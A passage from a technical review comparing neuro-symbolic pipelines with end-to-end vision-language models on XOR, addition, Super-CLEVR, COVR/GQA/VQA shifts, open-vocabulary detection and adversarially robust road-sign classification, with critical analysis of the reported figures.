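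However, the recogniser received more informative labels than the end-to-end model. For XOR, the answer label had two possible values, while the concept labels identified all three digits in an image. For the shape-colour rule, the end-to-end model received one "True" or "False" per image, while the recogniser received six names. These richer labels may explain some of the pipeline's lead. A VLM that learned to write down the concepts and then work through the rule in text would have had the same information and been a stronger competitor than any of the systems in the test.

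Chen and colleagues suggest that the features a VLM uses to recognise concepts are more stable across distributions than those it uses to reason. The results for XOR and the coloured shapes fit this explanation well. The addition results fit it less well, since tuning raised accuracy by 32 points on three-digit numbers but only one point on seven-digit numbers.

Slightly less than half of that 33-point drop comes from having more digits to read, and the rest from reading each digit less accurately. The tuned recogniser's score on three-digit addition corresponds to misreading about 2.4% of digits. At that rate, it would read all fourteen digits correctly in 71% of the seven-digit images. It did so in 53%, which implies that its error rate per digit nearly doubled, to about 4.4%.

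Concept labels also prevent reasoning shortcuts such as swapping 0 and 1. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog only on the answers to four-digit XOR, with a separate network for each position, it answered 99% of questions correctly but recognised just 51% of the digits.

### A second VLM

Chen and colleagues also ran the comparison with a second VLM, and one result goes against the main conclusion. After end-to-end fine-tuning on three-object scenes, this VLM scored 97.7% on the shape-colour rule in seven-object scenes, compared with 57.76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on answers can therefore carry over to larger scenes, at least for some combinations of model and rule.

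The shape-colour rule may have helped, because a network can check it by comparing pairs of objects side by side, while XOR needs a result that changes with every digit. But this doesn't explain why one VLM succeeded and the other failed on the same rule. With only two VLMs in the comparison, it's hard to say which is the exception.

### New colours, angles and shapes

Other tests kept the number of objects at three and changed their appearance. The changes to the digits were mild (red ink or a ten-degree rotation). The end-to-end fine-tuned VLM stayed close to its normal accuracy on both addition and XOR, so its failure on longer rows was not due to a general inability to cope with new images.

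The changes were larger for the coloured shapes. The fine-tuned VLM's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 79.83% when every object had a colour that never occurred in training, and to 72.88% with new shapes. VLC lost less accuracy, both before and after concept fine-tuning. Across the three ordinary test sets and the six altered ones, VLC with the tuned recogniser was the most accurate system on seven and second on the other two.

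ViperGPT did very badly, falling from 19.71% to as little as 0.60% on addition and from 96.56% to roughly 50% on the shape-colour rule. Its program for that rule queries the VLM with an open question about each object's colour, then checks whether objects of the same shape got the same answer. If the VLM labels one object "teal" and another of the same shape and colour "turquoise", the program wrongly finds a mismatch. This may partly explain the poor results, and it would be a fault of the interface as much as of the models.

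### Model size and running time

Larger VLMs improved the pipeline more reliably than they improved direct answering. Chen and colleagues compared models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on images with five objects. Concept accuracy rose by 13% on addition, 19% on XOR and 58% on the coloured shapes, despite a slight dip between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. Direct answering also improved on addition and the coloured shapes but stayed at around 50% on XOR. Replacing the language model in Prism with a larger one raised its XOR score by only two points. As with the smaller models, the set-up asked for an immediate answer.

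The end-to-end fine-tuned VLM was the fastest system. It took 38 to 50 seconds on each three-object test set, while VLC with the untuned VLM took 198 to 452 seconds. The fine-tuned VLM is faster because it no longer needs examples in its prompt to produce the right format. A recogniser tuned on concepts could presumably drop the examples too, which would make VLC about as fast.

### What VLC received in advance

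The comparison between three and seven objects does not test whether VLC can extend a rule. Each length needs its own circuit, so VLC had the correct rule for every length from the start, and only its recogniser had to handle anything new.

This is a legitimate advantage when the rule is known, and it takes little work to provide, because a short loop can generate the formulas for any length. The end-to-end models also received the rule, but in words, and had to work out how to apply it. The experiment measures how much accuracy a system loses by leaving that step to a network that answers immediately. It doesn't measure how well a pipeline would do if a language model had to write the formulas, which Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to do.

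The reported uncertainty is also too small. Most results have a standard deviation below 0.2 points over five runs, but those runs repeat the evaluation with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues' code release lists one fine-tuned checkpoint per task for each kind of training, so the spread seems to leave out differences between training runs. Bahdanau and colleagues found that such differences can be large for NS-VQA on questions with new combinations of phrases. With 3,000 test images, chance alone can also shift scores near 50% by up to about 1.8 points. ViperGPT's 1.2-point lead over VLC on five-object scenes is therefore too small to mean much, and so is the one-point gain from concept fine-tuning on seven-digit addition.

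### How many scenes were True?

The shape-colour scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the right answer was True. Chen and colleagues describe the shapes and colours as randomly chosen. If each object gets its shape and colour independently, with equal chances, the rule becomes harder to satisfy as the scene grows:

| Objects | Scenes where the answer is True | Score for always answering False |
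|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

On such a test set, a system that always answered False would beat untuned VLC on both five-object and seven-object images. It would also beat the second VLM's 97.7%, so that score could reflect a tendency to answer False in crowded scenes.

VLC's errors suggest that the test set was more balanced than the table implies, probably with many more True scenes. With seven objects and independent draws, a single random misreading would change the answer in fewer than 2% of scenes. The untuned VLM misread something in 38% of the seven-object images, and VLC gave the wrong answer in 8% of all images, or about one in five of those misread. That is far more than independent draws would produce, unless the misreadings followed an unusual pattern or many replies were unreadable.

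The generator allows for this because users can configure the number of shapes per image and the rule, according to the *rsbench* website. The suite's ready-made version of the task uses a different rule that compares several images. Reporting accuracy separately for True and False scenes would show how much of each score comes from a preference for one answer. The XOR results don't have this problem, because random digits give about as many rows with an odd number of 1s as with an even number.

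### Related tests and newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three tasks with newer models. The language models and VLMs in the main comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. A current model that writes out its reasoning would very likely solve seven-digit XOR once it had the digits. It could also read the digits and then apply the rule with a line of code, which would effectively make it a two-stage pipeline. The figures for direct answering and Prism are best read as results for small models that could neither write out their reasoning nor run code.

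Studies of related tasks suggest that the underlying difficulty lasted into 2026. *OrdinalBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can follow a counting procedure across an image. Many models were good at recognising static patterns, but their accuracy fell towards chance when they had to count in steps larger than one. *OrdinalBench* attributes this drop to models having trouble keeping track of their place in the procedure. XOR also requires this tracking.

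*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) analysed the internals of a VLM built to count the black stones on a Go board, with up to 120 stones. The VLM counted perfectly within the range of its visual training but failed from 50 stones on, even though it had learned the larger numbers from text. A simple linear readout of its visual features still gave the true count, but this information faded as it passed through the language layers that produce the answer.

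This finding also matters for pipelines, because a VLM used as the recogniser has to output its concepts through the same language layers. It may therefore fail to name something that its visual features represent correctly, and an exact rule can't correct that error. Reading the concepts directly from the visual features, as concept bottleneck models do, might help, but Chen and colleagues' systems all rely on the VLM's text.

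Other pipelines with explicit rules show a similar mix of higher accuracy and gradual decline. Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Finite and Pushdown Automata*, tested systems on evaluating arithmetic expressions in images. The VLMs got none right. The neuro-symbolic automaton, a simple machine with a memory stack that reads symbols one at a time, scored 88% with two operands and declined steadily as the expressions grew. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites earlier systems that learned on short numbers and added longer ones better than neural baselines did, and others that went from small sorting problems to larger ones. It presents these as encouraging results from structured settings and raises the question of how far such gains depend on the encoded knowledge still being valid in the new setting, a condition that Chen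 and colleagues guaranteed by design.

A newer system does not need a person to supply the rule. In *Write Once, Plan Many* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a VLM studied one scene from a planning problem and produced a renderer and a model of how actions change the scene. The system used these to test and refine two programs, one that reads a scene and one that plans, without any labelled solutions. The finished programs handled new scenes without calling the VLM for each one. Across fifteen variants of such problems, they found a successful plan 99.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the best competing method that treated each scene separately. This gap is much smaller than most of those between VLC and the neural reasoners on large images.

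## Visual question answering under different kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues changed only the images and supplied the correct rule. In ordinary visual question answering, the wording of questions, the mix of objects and the names for those objects can change too. Two studies from 2022 compare pipelines with end-to-end models on each of these changes separately. The end-to-end models date from 2018 to 2021 and are much weaker than current VLMs, so the results are better evidence of how each design fails than of which one to use today.

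### Four factors in Super-CLEVR

Li and colleagues built Super-CLEVR, the benchmark of rendered vehicles, to vary one factor at a time. Each scene contains three to ten vehicles drawn from 21 models.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Visual complexity | Plain vehicles; vehicles with differently coloured parts; the same with textures |
| Question redundancy | No superfluous descriptions; some superfluous attributes; every possible attribute and relation |
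| Concept distribution | Concepts equally common; slightly uneven; long-tailed |
| Concept compositionality | Random pairings of shape and colour; two versions that link colour to shape |

The Super-CLEVR study trained five systems on each version of its dataset and tested them on the others. FiLM (2018) is a small end-to-end network. mDETR (2021) is an end-to-end model pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs and then trained on Super-CLEVR. The other three are NS-VQA, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NSCL), and P-NSVQA, a new version of NS-VQA that reasons with probabilities.

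Li and colleagues measure robustness by relative degrade. If a system's accuracy is a on the version it trained on and b on another version, then

relative degrade = (a − b) / a

For example, mDETR fell from 90.4% to 66.3% when it trained on fully redundant questions and then met questions with no redundancy, a relative degrade of 26.7%. (For concept distribution, they use the drops from common to rare concepts and from long-tailed to reversed frequencies, divided by accuracy on balanced data.) These are the published averages:

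| Factor | FiLM | mDETR | NSCL | NS-VQA | P-NSVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual complexity | 4.03% | 9.81% | 15.57% | 17.48% | 12.88% |
| Question redundancy | 21.33% | 19.05% | 0.92% | 1.72% | 0.84% |
| Concept distribution | 28.46% | 36.34% | 37.44% | 20.92% | 13.72% |
| Concept compositionality | 9.04% | 9.45% | 15.40% | 11.44% | 7.00% |

These figures seem to overstate the losses. Applying the published formula to the published accuracies gives about half the value in each of the last three rows, probably because Li and colleagues added pairs of drops instead of averaging them. The average loss from redundancy is then about 10% for the end-to-end models and under 1% for the symbolic ones. The visual complexity figures don't match the formula either, but NS-VQA still loses most and FiLM least. The accuracies themselves are easier to interpret:

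| Training data | Test data | FiLM | mDETR | NSCL | NS-VQA | P-NSVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles | Same | 60.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Plain vehicles | Textured vehicles | 56.0% | 79.7% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| Fully redundant questions | Same | 71.5% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| Fully redundant questions | No redundancy | 53.5% | 66.3% | 90.3% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
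| Long-tailed concepts | Same | 63.0% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| Long-tailed concepts | Reversed frequencies | 46.7% | 57.0% | 55.1% | 71.3% | 79.7% |

### Why redundant questions do little harm to a pipeline

Suppose a scene has only one bus and the question is "What colour is the large bus behind the cyan car?" The program finds the cyan car, keeps the objects behind it, then keeps the buses, then the large ones, and reads off the colour. If the question were "What colour is the bus?", the program would find the bus and read off its colour. Both programs select the same bus, so the extra steps matter only if the parser mistranslates them or the recogniser gets one of the extra attributes wrong. A simple parser was over 99% accurate here.

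NS-VQA's recogniser also isn't trained on the questions, so it can't learn to associate their phrasing with answers. NSCL does learn from questions and answers, yet it is just as stable, so running the question step by step seems to be enough to produce this stability.

The end-to-end models lost the most accuracy when the test questions lacked the redundancy of the training questions. In the opposite shift, from no redundancy to full redundancy, mDETR fell only from 83.9% to 78.5%. Full descriptions reveal a lot about the scene, and the networks may have learned to rely on them. FiLM's results fit this explanation, since it scored 71.5% when trained and tested on fully redundant questions and little more than 50% on the other two versions.

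### Textures, rare concepts and new combinations

Visual complexity had the opposite effect. When the vehicles changed from plain to textured, NS-VQA lost 22 points and mDETR lost 14. Li and colleagues suggest that the simple modules of symbolic systems process visual signals less well than dense networks do. mDETR may also have benefited from its pretraining, whereas NS-VQA's recogniser learned its concepts from Super-CLEVR's own images. FiLM lost little, but it started at only 60%.

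The loss depends heavily on the training images. After training on textured vehicles, NS-VQA scored between 92.7% and 94.1% on all three versions. Varied training images therefore removed the loss, at least for textures of the same kind as those in training.

Every system trained on long-tailed data did badly when tested on data where the rare concepts were common. NS-VQA lost 21 points, compared with 34 for mDETR and 36 for NSCL. NS-VQA trains recognition and reasoning separately, so the frequencies of objects and of answers can't reinforce each other, though its recogniser can still favour common concepts. NSCL's large loss shows that explicit reasoning steps give little protection when the concepts are learned from skewed questions and answers.

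Super-CLEVR's results on new combinations probably mix two shifts. When the five systems trained on random pairings and were tested on linked ones, each system's accuracy was within two points of its accuracy after moving from untextured to textured vehicles. That would happen if the linked versions used textured vehicles and the random version didn't. Comparing the two linked versions avoids this problem, and in that comparison NS-VQA lost only 1% to 2% of its accuracy, while mDETR lost 4% to 6%. On this evidence, the pipeline copes better with new combinations than the published 11.44% implies. NS-VQA's sharp drop in accuracy on CLEVR-CoGenT doesn't contradict this, because cubes and cylinders never share a colour in that dataset's training images, whereas Super-CLEVR's versions seem to change only how often each pairing occurs.

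### Probabilistic NS-VQA

P-NSVQA keeps the recogniser's probabilities while the program runs. Every object starts with a score of 1. Each filter multiplies an object's score by the probability that it has the required attribute, so after "large" and "bus":

score of object k = P(k is large) × P(k is a bus)

The probability of a spatial relation such as "left of" rises smoothly with the distance between the two objects' centres. "Same colour" compares the colour probabilities of two objects, and "or" combines two scores, p and q, as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

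Suppose a scene contains a large bus and a truck. For the bus, the recogniser gives a probability of 0.9 for "bus" but only 0.45 for "large". For the truck, it gives 0.3 for "bus" and 0.9 for "large". NS-VQA records a small bus and a large truck, so its search for a large bus finds nothing. In P-NSVQA, the bus scores 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 and the truck 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the program picks the bus.

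The method has a weakness in counting, where it includes only objects that score at least 0.7. If the recogniser rates each of an object's three attributes at 0.88, the object scores 0.68 and is not counted.

On the default version of Super-CLEVR, adding probabilities to NS-VQA raised accuracy from 92.8% to 95.8%. The gains were larger under shift, at 6.7 points when vehicles changed from plain to textured and 8.4 points when object frequencies changed from long-tailed to reversed. Published relative degrade fell by 4.6 percentage points on visual complexity, 7.2 on distribution and 4.4 on compositionality. It fell by only 0.9 on redundancy, where NS-VQA had lost almost no accuracy. These gains depend on the recogniser not being overconfident.

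### The same comparison on photographs

Li and colleagues repeated the redundancy test on GQA's photographs. They removed redundant steps from the programs and generated new questions from the shortened programs. The third column is based on the assumption that the published drops are in percentage points.

| System | Original GQA questions | Drop without redundancy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
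| mDETR | 61.7% | 14.6 | 47.1% |
| NSCL | 56.1% | 2.6 | 53.5% |
| NS-VQA | 39.6% | 7.0 | 32.6% |
| P-NSVQA | 39.7% | 5.8 | 33.9% |

NS-VQA's accuracy drops by half as many points as mDETR's, but it is still about 15 points less accurate after the shift. Its advantage is small in relative terms, with a drop of 18% against mDETR's 24%. Only NSCL, in a version adapted to photographs, overtook mDETR. Using probabilities raised NS-VQA's accuracy on the original questions by less than 0.1 points, so the gains they brought on rendered vehicles didn't carry over to photographs.

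### Unrelated photographs and swapped objects

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) uses photographs throughout. In its neuro-symbolic pipeline, a trained network turns each photograph into a scene graph, which lists objects with their attributes and relations. A fine-tuned language model (T5 in the results below) writes the programs. The end-to-end models are VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VinVL, all from 2019 to 2021.

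The first test uses COVR, a benchmark of questions about sets of up to five photographs. For example, to count how many of three photographs show two bottles, the system answers the question three times, each time for one of the original photographs and two unrelated ones, and then adds up the answers. For yes-or-no questions, a single "yes" makes the combined answer "yes".

| Questions | System | Original set | Split and recombined |
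|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | VisualBERT | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Counting | Pipeline | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Yes or no | VisualBERT | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Yes or no | Pipeline | 70.9% | 70.8% |

VisualBERT answered "no" to 93% of the yes-or-no questions about split sets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to associate irrelevant photographs with that answer. Part of VisualBERT's drop in accuracy comes from the design of the test, because one wrong answer can make the combined result wrong. The pipeline processes each photograph separately, so regrouping the photographs doesn't change what it recognises in them. Its stability is therefore little evidence of how good its recogniser is. The recogniser was in fact poor, since with correct scene graphs the pipeline would have answered 99.9% of the original counting questions correctly instead of 49.0%.

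The second test, on GQA, changes the question by replacing the object it mentions with another one. This lowered the end-to-end models' accuracy by 15 to 17 points. VinVL, the best of them, fell from 89.1% to 73.3%, while the pipeline went from 74.3% to 74.1%. The pipeline trailed VinVL by 14.8 points on the original questions and led by only 0.8 points on the altered ones.

### New quantifiers and new types of question

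Zhu and colleagues also reworded quantifiers, the phrases that state how many or what share. Some changes keep the meaning, such as "at least" to "no less than", while others reverse the answer, such as "at least" to "less than". They added five examples of each new wording to the training data and retrained the systems, though in the pipeline they retrained only the parser.

| Change | VisualBERT, no examples | VisualBERT, five examples | Pipeline, no examples | Pipeline, five examples |
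|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" to "no less than" (counting) | 54.0% | 56.3% | 21.5% | 39.2% |
| "At least" to "no less than" (yes or no) | 68.3% | 78.7% | 48.4% | 69.8% |
| "At least" to "less than" (yes or no) | 21.1% | 45.5% | 52.9% | 70.7% |
| "All" to "either none or only some" | 36.2% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| "No" and "some" exchanged | 74.9% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.1% |

With the original wording, the pipeline scored about 49% on counting questions and 75% to 78% on the others. Unfamiliar phrases greatly lowered its scores, whether or not the meaning changed, because the parser wrote incorrect programs. Five examples recovered most of the loss on yes-or-no questions and a little over half on counting questions.

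The change in wording had little effect on VisualBERT's answers. When "less than" replaced "at least", the end-to-end models gave the same answer as before in 96% of cases, although the right answer had reversed. Giving the same answer doesn't lower accuracy when the new phrase means the same as the old one, which probably explains why VisualBERT's accuracy on the counting questions stayed at about 54%.

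In the third test, certain kinds of question are missing from training. When the test questions combined familiar properties in new ways, the pipeline lost at most 1.5 points and VisualBERT lost 4 to 8. Entirely new question types were much harder for both:

| New question type | VisualBERT, with training on it | VisualBERT, without | Pipeline, with training on it | Pipeline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
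| Which of two objects is it? | 62.6% | 1.6% | 62.0% | 46.2% |
| Does an object have this attribute? | 75.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 24.9% |
| Do all these objects share an attribute? | 76.9% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 44.8% |

VisualBERT did well on the third type, perhaps because the training data contained similar sentences comparing two objects. The similarity didn't help the parser because the programs for the two kinds of question differ.

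The pipeline's scores here depend heavily on a manual redesign of the programming language. COVR's original programs use a separate operation, choose_name, for choosing between two objects. A parser trained without this operation can't produce it, and with the original language the pipeline scored 0% on all three new types. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a general "choose" operation that takes "name" as an input, and changed other operations in the same way, so the parser could build programs from parts it had seen. Because the redesign was aimed at this kind of test, the results show what is possible with a suitable language more than how a ready-made pipeline would perform.

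### The mattress and the bed

The fourth test moves systems from GQA to VQA, an older benchmark with questions written by people. Here the pipeline failed almost completely.

| System | Test benchmark | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, trained on GQA | GQA | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| LXMERT, trained on GQA | VQA | 86.4% | 78.7% |
| LXMERT, trained on VQA | VQA | 97.4% | 90.0% |
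| Pipeline, trained on GQA | GQA | 78.6% | 60.1% |
| Pipeline, trained on GQA | VQA | 52.0% | 8.3% |

VQA has no annotated programs or scene graphs, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't train the pipeline on it. In a sample of 40 VQA questions, the parser got more than 75% of the programs right, and fewer than 10% needed an operation that the language lacked. The main problem was a mismatch between the program and the scene graph. A correct program might search for a "mattress" in a scene graph that lists a "bed", and then stop with an error. About 80% of the programs for open questions named an object that was missing from the scene graph, compared with 5% on GQA.

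Similar mismatches occur in 9.5% of GQA validation questions. A dictionary built from the training data resolved nearly all of them, but it didn't cover the names people use in VQA.

The recogniser missed objects partly because of different names and partly because the objects looked different from those in GQA. The 80% figure doesn't separate these causes. Fixing both would still leave a gap. Assuming every program with a missing object gave a wrong answer, the pipeline answered about 42% of the remaining open questions correctly, compared with 63% by the same calculation on GQA.

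### Which component the shift affects

The two studies suggest that a pipeline's robustness depends on which component has to handle something new. Accuracy hardly changes with redundant words, unrelated photographs or swapped objects, which give the parser and the recogniser familiar kinds of input. The parser fails on new quantifiers, as it did on the new phrase combinations in CLOSURE. The recogniser fails on textures and rare colours, as it did on larger numbers of objects in Chen and colleagues' tests. When the pipeline was moved to VQA, most programs were correct, but the parser and the recogniser no longer used the same names.

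The end-to-end models lost accuracy in nearly every test, including some where the pipeline lost none. However, they did not depend on a fixed list of names that new inputs could fall outside, and LXMERT's loss on VQA was moderate. The pipeline's failures are easier to locate and often take little work to repair, as with the five new examples, but they can make the system nearly useless until someone repairs them.

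### Open-vocabulary detectors

Zhu and colleagues' recogniser could only name objects from a fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector takes the name as text along with the image, so a program can search for a "mattress" even if no fixed list includes it. NePTune uses this kind of detector, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi got good results with it on video-game images. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that such detectors have removed much of the vocabulary problem for everyday objects but not for specialised ones. Most of these tests use average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

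SAM 3 is a detector from Meta that takes short noun phrases as input. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached an average precision (AP) of 61.0 on ODinW13, a collection of 13 datasets with mostly common objects, without training on any of them. Its AP also changed little with image style, from 56.4 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, to 55.7 on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of object in other styles. But its AP on Roboflow100-VL was only 15.2.

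*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) collects 100 datasets whose class names are hard to interpret without explanation, including scientific terms, acronyms, and words such as "block" and "set" in their volleyball sense. Grounding DINO, the detector in NePTune, scored 15.7 on average and 2.1 on medical images. Small detectors fully trained on each dataset averaged about 55, so the objects are recognisable and much of the difficulty lies in connecting them to their names. Adding written instructions to the class names lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 13.3 to 6.1. Ten labelled examples per class raised Grounding DINO's score to 33.3 and SAM 3's to 36.5.

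More recent tests give similar results. In *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste, the best open-vocabulary detector averaged 42.4 at the first level of the label scheme and 19.3 at the second. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the object enough. The detector in *ExDet* (2026) scored 26.2 when moved from one large dataset to another without adaptation. It scored almost as well on the rarest third of categories (25.1), so rare objects weren't the main difficulty in that test.

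### Synonyms, absent objects and short lists

The choice of word affects detection even for everyday objects. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) gave four detectors several equivalent names for each of 30 kinds of object, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". They measured the difference in average precision (AP) between the best and worst name for each kind, then averaged it over the 30 kinds.

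| Detector | COCO, average | COCO, gap | LVIS, average | LVIS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 23.4 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.4 | 71.6 | 5.1 |

In one photograph, OWL-ViT put the same box around a person for "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, a program that searches for "human" finds no one. This is the same problem as with the mattress, although it now affects fewer objects and depends on the detector.

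A newer problem is that a detector may report an object that isn't there. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) shows Grounding DINO confidently labelling a golden retriever "tractor". A version of LLMDet, a related detector, reported an average of 2.4 false objects per query for something absent from the image. Zhu and colleagues' pipeline stopped with an error when it couldn't find an object, which at least made the failure visible. After a false detection, the program continues and gives a wrong answer.

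Short lists of names make such errors more likely, and pipelines tend to use short lists because they name only the objects in the question. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted a large version of Grounding DINO with eight classes instead of all 80 in COCO. AP on those eight classes fell by 16.2 points. In one image, the detector labelled a vase as a bowl because "vase" wasn't on the list. They recovered 79% of the loss by adding names of other things in the image, which the detector could use as context but not report. A separate image model proposes the extra names, and the method needs no training.

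Grounding DINO and LLMDet both mix the text into the image features early. Ruis and colleagues trace the false detections to this mixing, and Zhang and colleagues found that detectors whose image features don't depend on the text lost little from short lists. OWLv2, the most stable detector in the synonym test, has this second design. OWL-ViT does too, but it was sensitive to wording, so the design doesn't guarantee stability. Ruis and colleagues note that early mixing helps with complex descriptions, such as ones that pick out one person in a crowd. A pipeline should need this ability less, because its program has already broken the description into simple names.

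## Rules that correct recognition errors and resist attacks

In most of the pipelines so far, the reasoning step is applied as if the recognised concepts were correct, so an exact rule can avoid adding errors but can't correct existing ones. But rules can correct errors if the concepts provide overlapping information. For example, a stop sign has eight sides and carries the word STOP, so a system that checks for both has some protection if it gets one wrong.

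Most research on this idea concerns adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image, chosen to make a network fail. An attack is an extreme kind of covariate shift, because the image changes but the right answer doesn't.

### Outvoting a mistaken network

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built a road-sign system of this kind in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. A main network classifies the whole sign, and separate detectors look for single features, such as an octagonal border. Two kinds of weighted rule connect the features to the classification. A permissive rule goes from feature to sign ("an octagon means a stop sign"), and a preventative rule goes from sign to feature ("a stop sign must be an octagon").

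The system is a factor graph, a network of variables joined by factors that score how well their values fit together. To decide whether an image shows a stop sign, it scores "yes" and "no". Leaving out a constant for how common each answer is, the formula is:

P(answer) ∝ exp(weight of the main network, if it agrees + weights of all rules the answer satisfies)

Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause the main network to classify it as a speed-limit sign, but two detectors find an octagon and the word STOP. The main network has a weight of 2, and the two permissive rules have a weight of 1.5 each. "Not a stop sign" scores 2, because it agrees with the main network but breaks both rules. "Stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 3, so its probability is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%, and the system corrects the error. With the octagon detector alone, "stop sign" would score only 1.5 and have a probability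 of 38%, so the system would still misclassify the sign.

The preventative rule makes no difference here, because both answers satisfy it when the detector finds an octagon. It helps with the opposite mistake, when the main network classifies a speed-limit sign as a stop sign and the detector finds no octagon.

The system learns the weights from data. A main network that is almost perfect on ordinary images would get nearly all the weight, so Gürel and colleagues randomly flipped its output in some of the training examples. The share they flipped reflects a guess about how common attacks will be.

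They also prove a condition under which the system beats the main network. It assumes that the models make independent errors, given the right answer and whether the image is an attacked one. Let a be the main network's average accuracy over clean and attacked images, and let there be n permissive and n preventative rules. The condition is that, for clean and attacked images alike,

γ > √(4 ln(1 / (1 − a)) / (n + 1))

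The margin γ is the main network's accuracy minus one half, plus the rates at which one kind of detector votes correctly, minus the rates at which the other kind votes wrongly, all divided by n + 1. The two kinds can be assigned to these roles in two ways, and the condition uses the less favourable one.

For example, suppose a main network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, with equal numbers of each, so that a is 0.5. If every detector votes 90% of the time when it should and 10% of the time when it shouldn't, the condition requires seven rules of each kind. The condition is much stricter than necessary, since with three rules of each kind and equal weights, the detectors alone would be right about 99% of the time. Both calculations depend on errors being independent.

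### Road signs under attack and in fog

Gürel and colleagues tested the system on 12 types of German road sign. The table gives accuracy with an ordinary main network. The sticker test used a separate set of 40 stop signs, with the stickers added digitally.

| Test images | Main network alone | With detectors and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |
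| Weakest pixel attack | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Strongest pixel attack | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

The first row shows the drawback of voting, which can overrule the main network even when that network is right. An exact rule never produces a wrong answer from a correct set of concepts.

The gains under attack are large partly because the attacks in the table targeted only the main network. The detectors also receive a different version of the image, in which conventional image processing has isolated the sign's border or the outlines of its contents, removing much of what the attacker added.

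In another test, the attacker trained a substitute for the whole system and attacked that. The rules still helped an ordinary main network, raising accuracy from 24.3% to 37.5% at the highest attack strength. With a main network already trained to resist strong attacks, they lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.1% to 68.4%. Gürel and colleagues chose the assumed share of attacks separately for each group of tests and reported the best results, which somewhat overstates the system's performance. The gains persisted, however, when they fixed the share at one half.

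The last three rows matter most for ordinary distribution shift. They show the only three of 15 common corruptions that lowered the main network's accuracy by more than ten points. The rules helped least in fog, probably because fog obscures the border and lettering as well as the whole sign.

### Certifying the whole system

A certificate proves that no change to the image up to a certain size will alter the answer, whereas tests with known attacks can't rule out a better attack. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended certificates from single networks to recognisers followed by weighted rules.

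The first step is to limit how far an attack can move each recogniser's output. The researchers used randomised smoothing, which averages the output over many copies of the image with random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average output is p and the attacker's change has size at most C, the new output p′ satisfies

p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A matching formula gives the upper limit. If p is 0.9, a change of size σ can lower it to 0.61 at most, which leaves the decision unchanged. A change of size 2σ might lower it to 0.24.

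The second step is to find which allowed outputs do the most damage when the rules combine them. Yang and colleagues prove that checking this exactly is at least as hard as computing the answer's probability. For general weighted rules, computing that probability is #P-hard, as is the weighted model counting behind probabilistic executors.

The proof shows how a program that checks robustness could also compute the answer's probability. It adds an adjustable weight to every combination of true and false values that makes the answer true. The answer's probability is most sensitive to this weight when that probability is one half. Repeated calls to the checker can find the weight at which this happens, and that weight determines the original probability. A fast checker would therefore also solve the counting problem quickly.

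To get around this, Yang and colleagues assume that the rules are simple enough for exact inference. The probability is then a ratio of two sums, which they bound separately. The resulting bounds may overstate what an attacker can do, but never understate it. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, they can compute the exact limits.

The image test used 25 recognisers, for 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups. Under the rules, a gorilla is a great ape, for example, and nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The table gives the share of cases with a certified correct answer at σ = 0.25.

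| Recognisers under attack | Change of σ, with rules | Change of σ, single network | Change of 2σ, with rules | Change of 2σ, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 52.9% | 53.2% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

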